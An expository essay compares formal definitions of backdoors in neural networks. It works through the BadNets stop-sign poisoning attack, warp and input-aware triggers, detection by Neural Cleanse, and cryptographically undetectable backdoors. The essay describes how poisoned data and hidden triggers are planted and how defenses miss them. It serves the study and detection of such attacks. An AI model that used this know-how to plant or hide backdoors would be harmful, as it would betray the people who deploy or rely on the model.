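# Formal Definitions of a Neural Network Backdoor: What They Include and Exclude

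## What a backdoor is, and what a definition of one has to settle

A backdoor in a neural network is a behavior, usually planted on purpose, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs the network works as its user expects. The word comes from computer security, where it means a way around a program's security mechanism, often put there by the program's own developers (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018, *Have You Stolen My Model?*). In machine learning the informal description is fairly settled. *Deep Learning Backdoors*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), describes a model that "behaves legitimately for benign inputs" but switches to a malicious behavior that the attacker chose in advance when the trigger appears. Formal definitions share this rough picture but differ on much of the detail, so the same network can count as backdoored under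 one definition and clean under another.

### Classifiers and the stop-sign attack

Most of the definitions concern classifiers. A neural network classifier is a function F_Θ that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and computes a probability for each label. The label with the highest probability is the answer. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the parameters Θ, and a large network has millions of them. A designer chooses the number and size of the layers (the architecture), and training then adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs on a set of labeled examples as close as possible to the correct labels. No one writes the rule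 by which the network recognizes a stop sign, and it is hard to work out from the trained parameters.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) supplied the standard example of a backdoor. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network hands the job to an outside trainer. She fixes the architecture and accepts the parameters he returns only if the network reaches a target accuracy on images she has kept private. The trainer is dishonest and wants a network that passes this check but errs on inputs with a property he has chosen. He could easily do this by adding a second network that detects that property, the trigger, and overrides the first. But because the architecture is fixed, he has to find parameter values that make the user's network both classify ordinary inputs accurately and err when the trigger is present.

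Gu and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign detector, a network that locates and labels signs in photographs taken from a car. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. For each trigger, they copied training images of stop signs, pasted the trigger onto the signs in the copies, changed the copies' labels to "speed limit", and trained a network on the original and altered images together.

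Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs that a model classifies correctly, averaged 89.3 percent for the network with the yellow-square trigger and 90.0 percent for an honestly trained network. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For the yellow square it was 90.3 percent, meaning that share of stop signs with the square were classified as speed-limit signs. The bomb and flower triggers had slightly higher rates, at 94.2 and 93.7 percent. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. That test used a single photograph, and the whole experiment is an early one on a three-class task, so its percentages are poor evidence about present-day systems. It is useful here as a simple example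 on which to test any definition of a backdoor.

### Five parts of a definition

The obvious definition to draw from the example is "normal behavior except when a trigger is present". That phrase leaves five things open.

| Part of the definition | What it has to state | The stop-sign attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The model or behavior from which the backdoor deviates | A network with the same architecture, trained honestly |
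| Activation condition | The inputs on which the deviation occurs | Stop signs with the sticker |
| Change in output | What the model returns instead | "Speed limit" |
| Origin condition | Whether someone must have planted the behavior | A dishonest trainer planted it |
| Secrecy condition | From whom the behavior must stay hidden, or who must be unable to use it | The user, who measures accuracy on clean images |

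The baseline matters because stickers cause errors in clean networks too. Gu and colleagues' clean detector got 90.0 percent of clean signs right but only 82.0 percent of signs with the yellow square, so some of the errors would have occurred without any attack. Definitions also differ on how closely the backdoored model must match its baseline on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues ask only for sufficient accuracy overall. Li and colleagues, like Veldanda and Garg (2020) in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, require the backdoored model and the clean one to give the same output on every clean input. Read literally, this stronger condition excludes the standard example. The network with the bomb trigger recognized 76.3 percent of clean speed-limit signs and the clean network recognized 88.3 percent, so the two must have disagreed on some of them.

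The baseline that a backdoored model is compared with need not be a single trained network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) compares against a training algorithm, and hence against the whole range of models that honest training could have produced. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) starts from an original function that the attacker picks. Large pretrained models have no standard distribution of honest weights to compare with, so *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs one by adding carefully scaled random noise to the weights of one benign model. The paper argues that this does not weaken its guarantee, but "undetectable" there means undetectable relative to the chosen distribution.

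In the stop-sign case, the activation condition is whether the image contains the sticker. An ordinary image can meet this condition by accident, because people do put stickers on signs. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by using bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner is dark in all the clean images. The condition can also be more complicated than one sticker. Veldanda and Garg trained a network whose backdoor fires only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, and others that respond to any one of lipstick, sunglasses or colored eyebrows in a picture of a face. Some backdoors work only on inputs from one class. Christiano and colleagues make the trigger a single input, drawn at random, while Goldwasser and colleagues want the attacker to be able to turn any input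 into a triggered one by changing it slightly.

Attacks also differ in how they change the output. The sign attack aimed at one specific wrong label. In a variant, Gu and colleagues gave triggered signs a random incorrect label, and the network's accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3 percent. One of the digit attacks made the network read each triggered digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. Veldanda and Garg require only that the output on a triggered input be allowed to differ from the clean network's output. They ask for so little because defenses tend to rely on a particular kind of change and fail when it is absent. STRIP, one of the defenses they tested, blends an incoming image with other images and flags it if the label stays the same, on the assumption that a trigger always forces the same label. When set to wrongly reject 3 percent of clean inputs, STRIP let through 10.34 percent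 of triggered inputs in an attack that used a sunglasses trigger and one target label, and 99.22 percent in the next-digit attack.

Intuitions differ most over whether someone must have planted the behavior. Hitaj and Mancini hold that a backdoor differs from an ordinary error on an odd input because somebody deliberately trained the network to respond that way. They do not require malice, and they count as backdoors the watermarks that an owner trains into a network to recognize stolen copies later. Definitions that don't require deliberate planting include more cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural triggers, which are patterns that act like a trigger in a model nobody tampered with, and treats these as backdoors too. If a definition does require planting, whether a network has a backdoor depends partly on its history, which an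 examiner who has only the finished weights may be unable to check.

Finally, definitions differ in how well hidden a backdoor must be. In the BadNets scenario, the user sees nothing wrong because she measures only accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues call the trigger property secret, but a bystander who saw the Post-it note work could use one too. Goldwasser and colleagues require much more of an undetectable backdoor. No algorithm that runs in a feasible amount of time must be able to detect it, whether the algorithm can only query the model (the black-box version) or can read all the weights (the white-box version). They treat separately whether an outsider who has seen triggered inputs can make new ones, and call a backdoor that prevents this non-replicable.

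### What kind of thing the definition describes

Definitions can agree on all five parts and still apply the word "backdoor" to different objects. Gu and colleagues describe a model and compare it with another model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who inserts examples into a training set, so one can ask whether the data contain a backdoor before training any model. Hitaj and Mancini apply the word to inputs, defining a backdoor as "an instance or a set of instances" that the network assigns to a preset label. For Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One trains a classifier and returns it with a secret backdoor key, and the other uses the key to alter inputs.

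The key makes the backdoor a relation between a model and the person who holds the key. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a key that lets it find, for any applicant, a tiny change to the application that makes the classifier approve the loan, such as a change to the least significant bits of the requested amount. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank and the firm may hold the same weights, but only the firm can use the backdoor, and a definition stated in terms of the weights alone can't capture that difference.

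### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err, and it works on models nobody has tampered with. For example, changing the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts too small to notice may make an honestly trained network give it another label. Gu and colleagues mention an attack that used specially designed sticker patterns to make such a network misclassify stop signs. Those attackers had to fit the pattern to the network, whereas in BadNets the attacker chooses any sticker and fits the network to it. Christiano and colleagues note that adversarial examples can be thought of as triggers, but making one involves searching for a similar input, while making a backdoor involves searching for a model with similar outputs. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the size of the change also differs. For inputs of d numbers,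 naturally occurring adversarial examples require a change of roughly √d, while the backdoors they construct require roughly d^ε for some small ε. Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are 100 and about 2.5.

Data poisoning means changing part of the training data to change the trained model, as with the relabeled stop signs. An attack can require far less poisoned data than that example. Li and colleagues describe one on a face-recognition system that needed only five poisoned images in a training set of 600,000. Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on jointly trained networks in which poisoning 10 percent of the data made the network misclassify one class 99 percent of the time. The user would probably notice, since the errors show up on ordinary validation images. A dishonest trainer can also create a backdoor without poisoning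 the data, by changing the learning algorithm or setting the parameters by hand.

### Terms from cryptography and learning theory

The stricter secrecy conditions use terms from cryptography, where "hidden" means hidden from anyone with a realistic amount of computing time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the problem size n, so one that takes n² steps is efficient but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. It may also make random choices. A quantity is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that 1/2ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. When n is 10, the second number is much smaller, one in ten billion against about one in a thousand, but the definition concerns only what happens as n grows.

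Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm A has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The advantage is the gap between how often A answers 1 on samples from P and how often it does so on samples from Q:

| Pr(A(Z) = 1, Z drawn from P) − Pr(A(Z) = 1, Z drawn from Q) |

Suppose P consists of strings of 2n truly random bits, and Q consists of strings of the same length that a pseudorandom generator computes from a random n-bit seed. The two are very different as sets, since Q contains at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. An examiner with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether one yields a given string, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. If the generator is good, no efficient method can tell strings from P and Q apart noticeably better than guessing.

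PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard account of what it means to learn from examples. A learner sees random labeled examples of an unknown function and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a guess that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. Suppose an alarm sounds at every temperature from an unknown cutoff t upward, and the learner guesses that t is the lowest temperature at which it has seen the alarm sound. The guess is wrong only for temperatures between t and the guessed cutoff. Its error exceeds 5 percent only if every example missed the range just above t that contains 5 percent of the temperatures. The probability that m examples all miss this range is at most 0.95ᵐ, which is just under 1 percent for m = 90, so 90 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

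The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions it chooses from, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that sound an alarm above a cutoff temperature have VC dimension 1. The cutoff can be set above or below any one temperature, but no such rule sounds the alarm at the lower of two temperatures and stays silent at the higher. Rules that sound the alarm between two temperatures a and b have VC dimension 2. A very large class can still have a small VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions on strings of n bits that return 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. There are 2ⁿ of these functions, but the VC dimension is 1 because none of them returns 1 on two strings. Christiano and colleagues also prove that the VC dimension largely determines whether a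 defender with unlimited computing time can recognize a trigger when it arrives.

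## Trigger functions paired with target mappings

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers mostly define a backdoor as a pair of functions. The trigger function T turns an ordinary input x into a triggered input T(x). The target mapping η gives the label the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true label is y. A classifier f has the backdoor (T, η) if

- f(x) = y on most clean inputs x, where y is the true label of x, and
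- f(T(x)) = η(y) on most triggered inputs.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) gives a stricter form in which both equations hold for every clean image, and *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) has the same two equations. Networks trained on real data do not satisfy them exactly, so experimenters report clean accuracy for the first equation and attack success rate for the second. The definition does not specify how high either must be.

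In the stop-sign attack, T pastes a sticker onto the sign and η maps "stop" to "speed limit". The baseline is the true label, so one can apply the definition without an honestly trained network. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, do use such a network and require the backdoored one to be about as accurate on clean test data. The two equations don't require the behavior to have a particular origin or to be secret. Nguyen and Tran describe them as something an attacker makes the network learn, but one can test a finished network against the equations without knowing where its behavior came from.

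The two lines can conflict because ordinary images can contain the trigger by accident. For a photograph of a stop sign that already has a sticker on it, the first line requires the label "stop" and the second requires "speed limit". The definition is consistent only if the clean data contains few or no such pictures. For this reason, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) used a white square whose shape and color do not occur naturally in any of its images.

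### Patches, warps and triggers made for one input

The most common trigger function pastes a pattern onto the image:

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here p is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where m = 0 the image stays the same, where m = 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white pattern (brightness 1) with m = 0.1 becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The trigger's size is the sum of the mask values. A solid 4-by-4 square has size 16, which is about 1.6 percent of a 32-by-32-pixel image.

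In this formula, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value and the constants m and p. Nguyen and Tran's WaNet attack instead warps the image, so each pixel takes its color from a slightly different place in the original, which no fixed m and p can reproduce. They lay a 4-by-4 grid of control points over the image, give each point a random shift, scale the shifts to a chosen strength, and interpolate to get a smooth shift for every pixel. They generate the warp once and apply it to every image.

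WaNet also shows that a network may respond to something other than the T an attacker uses. When Nguyen and Tran trained networks only on clean images and warped, relabeled ones, the networks tended to learn pixel-level traces of the warping procedure rather than the warp itself. They therefore added a third kind of training image, with a randomly disturbed warp and the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the resulting network sent 99.55 percent of warped images to the target class, while correctly classifying 94.15 percent of clean images and 93.55 percent of images with a disturbed warp. The networks trained without these images presumably had backdoors for many trigger functions besides the intended one, since any function that left the same traces would have worked.

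A trigger can also differ from one input to the next. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network g alongside the classifier to generate a pattern g(x) for each image x. They call the attack strict if it meets two conditions. First, different images must get clearly different patterns, meaning that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ must exceed some fixed positive number. Second, an image carrying a pattern made for another image should still get its correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.32 percent, and the classifier correctly labeled 88.16 percent of images that carried a pattern made for a different image.

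The pair definition already covers the input-aware attack because it allows T to depend on x. Wang and colleagues' definition excludes the attack because it requires "a specific trigger" to send arbitrary inputs to the target label. They also distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks partly because an adversarial change works on only one image. By that test, the input-aware attack belongs with adversarial examples, even though the attacker trained the network to respond to it.

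### All-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific mappings

The simplest target mapping is constant, with η(y) = t for every y. This gives an all-to-one backdoor, the only kind Wang and colleagues' main definition covers. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the true label, usually as η(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes and "mod K" sends the last class back to the first. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from certain classes. Wang and colleagues call it "partial" and treat it as a weaker variant. Its target mapping is η(y) = t for the source classes and η(y) = y for the others, so a triggered input from any other class should keep its correct label.

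These mappings all make the attacker's label a function of the true label, but some attacks do not fit that form. One strategy in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) gives each poisoned image a label drawn at random from all the classes. If the trained network's predictions on triggered images are similarly random, they agree with any given η on about one image in K. The network then has no backdoor under the pair definition, even though the trigger ruins its accuracy.

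In *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), the attacker picks the target class during the attack. The trigger function takes the chosen class c as a second input, so a ten-class network has ten pairs (T_c, η_c), one for each constant target. The definition can describe this as ten backdoors in one network, but it cannot express that a single function produces all ten triggers.

### Counting successes in a ten-class example

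Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, and a tester has 1,000 images of each digit from 0 to 9. The network gets 98 percent of the images of each digit right, and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. The tester adds a trigger, a faint dot that never changes the network's answer. The trigger's attack success rate should be close to zero, but the measured rate depends on which images the tester counts.

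| Target mapping | Success rate over all 10,000 images | Success rate where η(y) differs from y |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one: every digit to 0 | 10.0 percent (980 zeros and 20 other digits) | 0.2 percent (20 of 9,000) |
| All-to-all: each digit to the next | 0.2 percent (about 22 of 10,000) | 0.2 percent (the same images) |
| Source-specific: 3 to 8, others unchanged | 88.2 percent (8,820 correct digits and about two 3s) | 0.2 percent (about 2 of 1,000) |

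In the all-to-one row, images of zeros inflate the attack success rate, because the network classifies them as 0 whether or not they have a dot. With two equally common classes, a dot that had no effect would still appear to succeed about 50 percent of the time.

The distortion shrinks as the attack improves. A trigger that turns 90 percent of the other digits into 0 scores 90.8 percent over all images if the network still reads 980 of the zeros correctly. The mistake matters little for an attack that succeeds 99 percent of the time, but it matters much more in testing whether a defense has removed a backdoor, since a remaining success rate of 10 percent could mean that the backdoor is gone.

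With the source-specific mapping, this error makes a clean network count as backdoored. Since η leaves most labels unchanged, a clean network with a useless dot as its trigger satisfies f(T(x)) = η(y) on most triggered inputs when all images are counted. Counting only inputs for which η(y) differs from y fixes this. A source-specific backdoor then needs a separate check that triggered digits other than 3 still get their correct labels, because otherwise the trigger may work on every digit.

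Papers differ on which inputs they include in the success rate. Guo and colleagues compute it on triggered samples from every class except the target. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) counts only inputs whose true label is not the target. The experiments in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) exclude images that the network misclassifies or already assigns to the target label. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole test distribution, so the dot would score 10 percent.

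### The standard, backdoor and perceivable risks

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a different survey from the one by Li, Ma and colleagues, turn the two lines of the definition into error rates and add a third quantity. In the notation used here, with probabilities taken over clean inputs and their labels:

- The standard risk is R_s = Pr(f(x) ≠ y), the error rate on clean inputs.
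- The backdoor risk is R_b = Pr(f(T(x)) ≠ η(y)), the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails.
- The perceivable risk is R_p = Pr(D(T(x)) = 1), where D is a detector that returns 1 if a person or a machine can recognize the triggered input as malicious.

The attacker wants all three risks to be low. A digit reader with 98 percent clean accuracy and a trigger that works 90 percent of the time has R_s = 0.02 and R_b = 0.10. The formula for R_b covers inputs from every class, including the target class, so for an all-to-one backdoor the useless dot gets a backdoor risk of 0.90. Excluding target-class inputs would raise it to 0.998.

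Li, Jiang and colleagues then describe poisoning attacks as a single minimization. The attacker takes a training set, sets aside a part of it to poison, and looks for a trigger and network weights that minimize

R_s(clean part) + λ₁·R_b(poisoned part) + λ₂·R_p(poisoned part)

λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight each of the attacker's goals gets. The BadNets attack is the case with a fixed trigger, λ₂ = 0, and λ₁ equal to the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. With 900 clean and 100 poisoned images, λ₁ is 1/9. An error on a clean image then adds 1/900 to the sum, and an error on a poisoned image adds 1/9 × 1/100, which is also 1/900. Every image has equal weight, so the minimization is ordinary training on the mixed data. In practice, a smooth loss function replaces the error counts, because error counts change in jumps and have no useful slope for training algorithms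 to follow.

At the other extreme λ₂ is infinite, and the attacker may use only triggers that the detector misses. If D returns 1 whenever the trigger changes the image by more than some distance ε, this yields attacks with invisibly small changes. (The survey prints the inequality the other way round, which would make the small changes the detectable ones.)

The perceivable risk is a limited secrecy condition. It depends on the choice of detector D, because a trigger can be obvious to one detector and invisible to another. In a human inspection test, WaNet's images had a fooling rate of 28.0 percent, compared with 2.6 to 7.7 percent for four older kinds of trigger. The condition also covers only the triggered inputs, so a network can have a perceivable risk of zero even if an examiner could find the backdoor in its weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues also classify attacks by the terms of this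 minimization, as discussed later.

### Why every accurate classifier has a backdoor if T is unrestricted

As it stands, the definition is far too broad because it doesn't limit what T may do to an input. Let f be any classifier that is correct on a share 1 − ε of clean inputs. Let η be any target mapping, as long as f outputs each label that η maps to on at least one input. Then some trigger function T gives f(T(x)) = η(y) on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs.

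To prove it, we pick for each label j a picture p_j that f assigns to j, and define T(x) = p_η(f(x)). T classifies x with f, applies η to the answer, and returns the picture for the resulting label. Whenever f(x) = y, T(x) is the picture for η(y), which f assigns to η(y). Since f(x) = y on a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, the claim follows. For an all-to-one mapping with target t, T returns p_t for every input, so the attack always succeeds. This T has the form of the patch formula, with m = 1 at every pixel and p = p_t.

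Applied to traffic signs, the "attack" replaces a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and the network correctly outputs "speed limit". The definition is flawed because its second line compares the network's output on T(x) with a label derived from x, while T(x) may have a different true label. Pham and Sun note in passing that replacing a whole image is "hardly interesting in practice". They are right about attackers, but a definition that includes this case does not distinguish a backdoored classifier from a clean one.

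Under a restriction that limits only how much T changes an input, an honestly trained network can still count as backdoored. For example, let T(x) be the nearest image to x that f assigns to η(y), found by a separate search for each x. This T merely produces adversarial examples. A useful restriction must therefore also limit how freely the change can vary with the input. Researchers have proposed three main repairs, which treat the cases discussed so far as follows.

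| Case | Small mask shared by all inputs | True label unchanged | Small stamp with a required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the target class replaces the image | Out | Out | Out |
| Adversarial change computed for each image | Out | In | Out |
| Small white square that an attacker planted | In | In | In |
| Warp | Out | In | Out |
| Pattern from a second network, different for each image | Out | In | Out |
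| Universal adversarial patch | In if unusually small for its network | In | In if small and reliable enough |

The middle column applies the label condition to T alone, without the rest of Manoj and Blum's definition.

### A small mask

Wang and colleagues start by observing that a planted trigger creates a shortcut to its target class. In a network without a backdoor, only a large patch can push every image into one class. If an attacker has planted a small trigger for class t, a patch no larger than that trigger can push every image into t, while the other classes still need large patches.

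Their program, Neural Cleanse, tests for this. For each label t it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimize

loss(t, f(T(x))) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term rewards patches that make the network answer t, and the second penalizes large ones. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99 percent of the images. It then compares the sizes across labels. It takes the median size, computes how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, multiplied by a standard constant of 1.4826, as the unit of measurement. A label counts as infected if its patch is smaller than the median by more than two units.

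Suppose the ten digits need patches of size 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, so one unit is about 18.5. The program flags the label with the patch of size 12, which is 75.5, or about 4.1 units, below the median. It does not flag the label with the patch of size 70, which is less than one unit below.

This rules out the trivial backdoor. Every label has a trigger that covers the whole image, so none of them stands out, and the search finds something smaller anyway. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, all six backdoored models scored above 3 units and all the clean models scored below 2. Where the attacker had poisoned the data, the patches the search recovered resembled the planted ones. For the digit task, the recovered patch had a size of 12 and the planted one 16. In a face-recognition model that other researchers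 had backdoored by adjusting particular neurons, the recovered patch had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger, and was in a different part of the image. As with WaNet, the network responded to much more than the attacker's T.

Read as a definition, the size test excludes several things that an attacker could plant:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a square larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out. The limit varies with the task: triggers of up to 39 percent of the image were detectable in a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, but only up to 18 percent in the digit reader.
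- **Many backdoors at once.** The test compares labels with one another, so it struggled once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had a trigger. Each of those labels still had an abnormally small patch by any absolute standard.
- **Source-specific backdoors.** The basic search needs one patch that works on inputs from all classes. Wang and colleagues found a source-specific backdoor by searching over pairs of source and target labels, which for ten digits means 90 searches rather than 10.
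- **Triggers without a small common patch.** The input-aware attack passed the test, and its inventors explain this by the absence of any small pattern that works on all inputs. WaNet passed too, once its training included the disturbed warps.

A definition can readmit some of these by measuring size in something other than pixels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* bounds each trigger in a space chosen to suit it. An image filter, for example, may alter every pixel but only slightly change the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values. The paper also reports a natural trigger in the frequency spectrum of an image, which looks like raindrops or water waves on the picture itself. The drawback is that whether a network has a backdoor then depends on which spaces the examiner searches.

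### A trigger that leaves the true label unchanged

Manoj and Blum restrict the meaning of the triggered input rather than its size. They consider two classes and assume a true labeler h* that gives the correct label of every input. A trigger function T, which they call a patch function, is fully consistent if h*(T(x)) = h*(x) for every x. Most of their results require this only with probability 1 over inputs drawn from the data distribution. Replacing every input with a picture of class t fails the condition because it changes the true label of every input from the other class.

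For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is between −5 and 5 and x₂ is 0 in all clean data. In an image, x₂ could be a corner pixel that is always dark. The true label is the sign of x₁, and T adds 1 to x₂, so T never changes the true label. Now take the classifier that returns the sign of x₁ + 10·x₂. On clean data, it always returns the true label. On triggered data, it returns the sign of x₁ + 10, which is always positive. A learner who trains a linear classifier to zero training error on enough poisoned data will end up with a classifier like this one.

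The attack works because the clean data leave one of the classifier's weights unconstrained. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom by memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that classifiers in the chosen class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true labeler on clean data with probability 1. They prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets that allowed trigger functions can produce, and that none exists if it is 0. The capacity is at least d − s for linear classifiers with a margin in d dimensions when the data are confined to s dimensions and the triggers add a fixed vector, which gives at least 1 in the example. It is 0 for one family of linear classifiers on data that fill a convex region, since moving the boundary mislabels some clean data. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension.

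The theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples. This number depends on the VC dimension, the desired success rate and the permitted chance of failure, but does not grow with the amount of clean data. The poisoned share of a very large training set can therefore be tiny.

Requiring a trigger to leave the true label unchanged admits most planted triggers, including warps and patterns that differ per input, and excludes a sticker so large that it hides the sign. It also admits adversarial examples, which by design keep the true label. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their allowed trigger functions can include such perturbations. Their definition excludes ordinary adversarial examples because it also requires that an adversary add triggered and relabeled examples to the training set and that the classifier result from training on them. Without this origin condition, adversarial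 examples would count as backdoors.

The condition also presupposes h*. For photographs, human judgment can stand in for it, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* has a related requirement of "human perception stability". But full consistency requires a definite label for every input, and people may be unsure how to label a heavily distorted image.

### A bounded stamp and a required success rate

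Pham and Sun want a condition that a program can check on a trained network. Their trigger is a stamp, a small rectangle of pixels that replaces part of each image at the same position. Given a stamp size and a rate θ, a network has a backdoor if, for some stamp of that size, some position and some target label t, it outputs t on at least a fraction θ of stamped images. The condition depends only on the network and a set of test images, not on an attacker, the training data or a second network.

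To show that no such stamp exists, Pham and Sun draw K images at random and try to prove that no single stamp changes the answer to t on all K of them. They do this by computing bounds on every neuron's value while the stamped pixels range over all possible colors. If a stamp with a success rate of at least 0.9 existed, it would work on all of five random images with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Samples of five on which no stamp works could then make up at most 41 percent of all samples. Finding clearly more than that is statistical evidence against the backdoor. For one small network and the target digit 0, the test took 95 rounds of sampling.

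They tried the method on 51 digit-reading networks, all trained on clean data, with stamps of 3 by 3 pixels. The first experiment used 100 fixed images per network. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target digit, they proved that no stamp works on all the images that remain after the exclusions described above. This doesn't rule out a stamp that fails on some of those images. The full method, which allows for stamps with a success rate below 100 percent, was so slow that they ran it on only six networks, and several runs timed out. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it cleared three of the six for every target digit.

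Pham and Sun's definition deliberately excludes general input-specific triggers, because adversarial examples are a restricted form of them. Proving that a network has no input-specific triggers would include proving local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given image alters the network's answer, which is already hard. The definition therefore excludes the input-aware attack and WaNet's warp, though Pham and Sun say their method could support some simpler functions of the image, such as a filter. It also excludes all-to-all backdoors, because a stamp has a single target label.

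The definition also doesn't depend on clean accuracy. Read literally, it implies that a network that outputs 0 for every image has a backdoor for every stamp, since stamped images are always classified as 0. Dropping the images that already have the target label, as Pham and Sun do in their experiments, removes this case.

### Universal adversarial patches

A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that makes a network give the wrong answer on many images, although nobody tampered with the network. Someone finds the patch by searching for it on the trained network, much as Neural Cleanse does. When the wrong answer is always the same label, the patch is a hard case for all three repairs because it has a fixed m and p and a constant η, like the trigger in BadNets. If it is small, does not cover the object and works on most images, no limit on T alone can distinguish it from a planted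 trigger.

With θ set to 0.8, Pham and Sun found 3-by-3 stamps that made an honestly trained network classify images as the digits 2 or 5. They call the result "slightly surprising" and suggest universal adversarial perturbations and the fairly low success rate as explanations. The stamps are still backdoors by Pham and Sun's definition. A higher θ would exclude some such stamps, but it would also exclude planted triggers that work less reliably.

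Wang and colleagues exclude universal perturbations because they concern an uninfected network and so belong to a different threat model. Their definition supports this, since it refers to a pattern "trained into" the network. Their test cannot make the same distinction because it measures only patch sizes. In a face recognizer with one planted backdoor, it flagged the right label and 23 others that nobody had attacked. Wang and colleagues regard the extra flags as useful warnings, because the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the rest.

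Whether to count such patches as backdoors depends on the definition's purpose. Someone deciding whether to deploy a network has reason to count them, since anyone who has the patch can use it just as they would a planted trigger. But a definition meant to establish whether a supplier cheated has to exclude them, which requires an origin condition. The remedy may also differ. Honest retraining from scratch removes a planted trigger, but the universal patch arose from honest training, so a retrained network may well have another one.

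## Triggers defined as sets of inputs or states of the network

A trigger function describes an attacker who changes an input before the network receives it. Some backdoors respond to unchanged inputs, and one responds to any input while the network is in a particular state. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) defines a backdoor without a trigger function, by specifying the triggering inputs directly.

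Let h(x) be the label a person would give to input x. It is undefined where the task has no answer, as when a classifier of vehicles and animals receives an abstract painting. A backdoor is a pair (S, w), where S is a set of inputs, the trigger set, and w gives each x in S a label w(x) that differs from h(x). A network f has this backdoor if, for some small ε,

- f(x) ≠ h(x) on at most a share ε of the inputs outside S that have a true label, and
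- f(x) ≠ w(x) on at most a share ε of the inputs in S.

Most backdoors of the form (T, η) fit this definition, with the set of all triggered inputs T(x) as the trigger set S and w(T(x)) = η(y). It also fixes two weaknesses of the pair definition. It places no conflicting requirements on a photograph of a stop sign that already has a sticker on it, because the first condition covers only inputs outside S. Swapping the photograph for a picture of a speed-limit sign no longer counts as an attack, because w must give wrong labels and "speed limit" is the correct label for that picture.

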